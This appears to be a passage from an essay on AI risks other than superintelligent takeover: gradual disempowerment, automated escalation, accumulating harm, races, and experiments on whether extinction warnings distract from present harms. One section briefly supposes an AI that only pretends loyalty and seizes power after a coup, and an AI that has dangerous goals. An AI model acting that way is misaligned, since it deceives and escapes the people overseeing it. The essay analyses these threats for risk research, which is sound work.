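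People might not notice when they have gone from delegating a decision to giving it up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in the armed forces could decrease too subtly for anyone to detect until commanders had already ceded their authority. A milder version of the problem already exists in customer service. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, complains about automated systems that permit only a few kinds of transaction and offer no way to ask for an exception. Customers lost the ability to argue their case as an unintended effect of companies saving money on call centres.

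The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse and for imagining a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and more recently American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and therefore well placed to organise. He also expects different countries to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. Europe's labour protections, for example, might soften the shock.

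This objection gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but less reason to think people would win. The machine-breakers did not stop the looms, and the screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts from people. Resistance would therefore work best early on, when AI had done the least harm and fewer people saw a reason to resist. Jedlička himself expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on AI, to take the other side.

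### A country in which every AI obeys

An invented example shows how people could lose influence even if engineers had solved the problem of misaligned goals. It is set in a democratic country where every AI is honest, competent and does what its user asks, and where no one is plotting anything.

A furniture company's director asks an AI to cut costs. The AI finds that AI systems and robots can do most of the work, and it recommends generous redundancy payments. A competitor that keeps its staff has to charge $100 for a table that now costs $60 elsewhere, and it goes out of business. Some of the customers who bought the cheaper table will lose their own jobs the same way next year.

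At first, 70 of every 100 dollars the government collects come from taxes on wages and workers' purchases. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 35 of every 100 dollars until the strike ends, and it has to negotiate. Twenty years later, only 14 of every 100 dollars come from these taxes, so the same strike costs the government 7 of every 100 dollars, and the factories keep running.

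A minister asks an AI which budget will most increase economic growth. It truthfully answers that a new power station for data centres will add more to growth than better schools, because the economy no longer needs many educated workers. A police chief asks for help keeping the roads clear, and the AI predicts each protest early enough for the police to legally move it to an empty car park.

People can still complain, and their AI assistants write good letters for them. But when a letter takes no effort to write, a politician can learn very little from it about how much the sender cares. When ten million such letters arrive, the politician has an AI send polite replies.

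Each AI in this story has followed its instructions, and no user asked for ordinary people to lose influence. Making each system even more faithful to its user would therefore not have prevented that loss. People's immediate aims in each decision conflict with what nearly all of those same people want in the long run.

The country still holds elections, and voters could elect a party that taxes the data centres and pays for the schools, so the example doesn't prove that disempowerment is inevitable. It does show that much more would depend on elections once strikes, taxes and protests no longer backed them up. The AI companies' owners would gain influence at first, but Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose it too, because one who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind one who let the AI decide.

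The change could also begin well before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the people on those teams mostly accept the AI's suggestions, their work may reflect their own values less and less but could still win on price and speed.

### Accidents and accumulating harm

An AI can also cause a disaster because it is limited or faulty, or because someone gave it a rigid instruction. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system instructed to respond automatically would have acted on the false report.

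Critch and Tsimerman describe how two countries could drift into this position. To look tough, leaders program their drone fleets to attack whenever the other side crosses a certain line. Each counterattack crosses one of the opponent's lines and triggers a larger counterattack. If every response is 20% more forceful than the last, the twentieth exchange is about 38 times as violent as the original incident. Diplomats could interrupt this escalation if it took weeks, but drones might complete it in minutes. This could happen even if both fleets followed their instructions perfectly and neither country wanted a war.

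Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider power grids in which many AI agents buy and sell electricity. One danger they identify is herding, in which agents react to the same signal in the same way at once. This could overload the system even if each agent made a reasonable choice.

Harm can also build up slowly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller problems weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

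Suppose three power lines each carry 60 units of electricity and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the lights stay on. Then an AI finds ways to run the grid more efficiently, and each line carries 80. Nothing seems wrong, and customers pay less. But if one line fails now, the other two have to carry 120 each, so they fail as well. The same fault now causes a blackout because the spare capacity that would have absorbed it was used up in small steps that seemed sensible.

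Kasirzadeh's example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a government that nobody believes will struggle to organise a response to a blackout.

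The weak point in Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that society could not recover. People often repair systems after they fail, as they have with aircraft. Jedlička objects that her scenario, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, has feedback that spreads harm but too little that contains it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but she would need to show why they would keep falling short. Her argument explains how a large disaster could happen more convincingly than why it would be permanent.

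When harm accumulates, institutions break down, whereas under gradual disempowerment, as in the imagined country, they work better than ever but serve ordinary people less and less. Neither danger requires a machine to outwit anyone. Close cooperation with an AI does not protect against accidents, because people who trust it may be slower to notice its mistakes. The hospitals that bought the sepsis tool wanted the same thing as its makers, but it still missed most cases.

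### Racing because a singularity seems near

In *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, Hassani (2026) worries less about the singularity than about people acting as if it had already happened and handing important decisions to systems that are still brittle. Believing it is about to happen could also be dangerous.

Chalmers described an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion, which could combine in a singularity. Fisher and Severini propose a third, a "competition explosion". If companies and governments believe that advanced AI is inevitable and that whoever builds it first will gain an enormous advantage, each has a strong reason to hurry. Their hurry brings the technology closer, which seems to confirm the belief. Fisher and Severini argue that if such AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

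Suppose two companies each think there is a probability p that the first to build superintelligence will win a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both hurry, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, it is certain to be first. Hurrying means skipping safety tests and risking accidents, which counts as a loss of 10.

Hurrying raises a company's chance of being first by 50 percentage points, whatever its competitor does. That increase is worth 50p, so the company gains by hurrying if 50p is more than 10, or p is more than 20%. If both companies put p at 15%, both are careful. If both put it at 25%, both hurry, and each still has only an even chance of being first but has lost 10 by hurrying. The technology could be the same in both cases, and the companies would run the same risks even if the prize did not exist.

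Pessimists may contribute to a race to build superintelligence by saying that it is close and will be overwhelmingly powerful. But a race also depends on the belief that the winner will be able to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whoever builds it will die along with everyone else, so a company that believed them would see nothing to gain by winning.

Jedlička points out that expecting a singularity can also prevent one. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the belief that a technological singularity is approaching. For example, frightened voters might successfully demand a halt. Anthropic's decision to briefly delay training its next model is a small sign that such beliefs can slow a company down. Whether people race therefore depends both on what they believe about the singularity and on whether they trust their competitors to stop.

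In an AI race, people compete with each other to build the machine. Each competitor may have an excellent partnership with its own AI, but that would only help it go faster. The public's interests conflict with those of both competitors, because everyone bears the risk of an accident while only the winner gets the prize.

| Danger | Who acts | Whose interests conflict | Why thinking of rivals or partners hides it |
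|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | A small group with obedient AI | The group and everyone else | Humans still give the orders, and the group and its AI cooperate well |
| Gradual disempowerment | Companies, officials and customers going about their business | People's immediate interests and their long-term ones | Nobody attacks, and every AI serves its user |
| Accidents and accumulating harm | People who rely on limited, faulty or rigid AI | Often nobody; sometimes those who save money and those who bear the risk | The AI need not want anything, and shared aims don't prevent mistakes |
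| Races | Companies and states | The competitors with one another, and with the public | The rivals are human, and each may work well with its own AI |

### Whether these are the main dangers

Some critics of the pessimists say that dangers like these are the real ones and that takeover by a superintelligence is a distraction. They have one good argument, which is that these four dangers require fewer assumptions. None depends on an AI having bad goals, and most could happen without an intelligence explosion.

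Pessimists can reply that their argument doesn't require a contest between equals, since a superintelligence could destroy people as a side effect, the way road builders kill ants. A danger that depends on fewer assumptions is more likely, other things being equal, but that doesn't make it worse. Extinction would be permanent, whereas people have overthrown dictators and rebuilt power grids.

The same events could also lead to a takeover by AI. A company in a race has less time to find out what goals its system has learned. If a society gradually hands its factories and armed forces to AI, a misaligned system would not need to seize them. Someone who stages a coup with AI instead of human help is especially vulnerable, because they must trust the AI completely and remove the people who might have stopped it. If the AI were only pretending to be loyal, the coup would put it in power instead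 of the plotter.

This reply makes it hard to treat the four dangers as alternatives to the AI takeover that pessimists fear, but it doesn't show that takeover is the most likely result. Takeover still requires an AI with dangerous goals and the ability to pursue them. Someone who doubts those premises can accept everything said about races and coups and still expect the harm to come from people.

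No agreed method exists for ranking these dangers. Statistical estimates need data, and Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented events are scarce or unreliable. Even for harms that are already happening, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reports that systematic figures on frequency and severity remain limited. Ranking also depends on values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that any judgement about disempowerment requires a view on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

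The dangers are also hard to sort. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into one category. Suppose a company in a race skips a test and misses a fault in an AI that a general then uses in a coup. Someone could count this as a race, an accident or a seizure of power, and the choice would affect how the dangers rank.

Counting how often people discuss a danger doesn't help much either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation featured more prominently in news coverage than in academic work, where it ranked seventh among types of risk and appeared in 46% of papers. Such counts measure attention, and journalists or researchers could be focusing on the wrong dangers.

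### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Talk of one danger might draw attention away from the others, even if nobody can rank them. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. El Louadi goes further, claiming that warnings of extinction divert funding and policymakers' attention, and lead the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

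*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best test of part of this claim. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter. Participants in June rated all three.

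The warnings did make people take existential risk more seriously. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, readers of the warnings also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

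In the second experiment, however, the warnings lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large short-term effect of this kind on ordinary readers.

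The experiments are much weaker evidence about laws and funding. A participant can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a parliament can't devote the same week to two bills, and a research grant goes to one project or the other. Reading five headlines is also very different from hearing government advisers repeat the same warning for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

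Researchers could study this by comparing budgets and laws before and after prominent warnings, such as the 2023 statement on extinction, but they would have to rule out other causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the related charge that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment in AI, and suggests a simpler explanation. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed may have made people worry about extinction. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could also have changed governments' priorities, regardless of the warnings.
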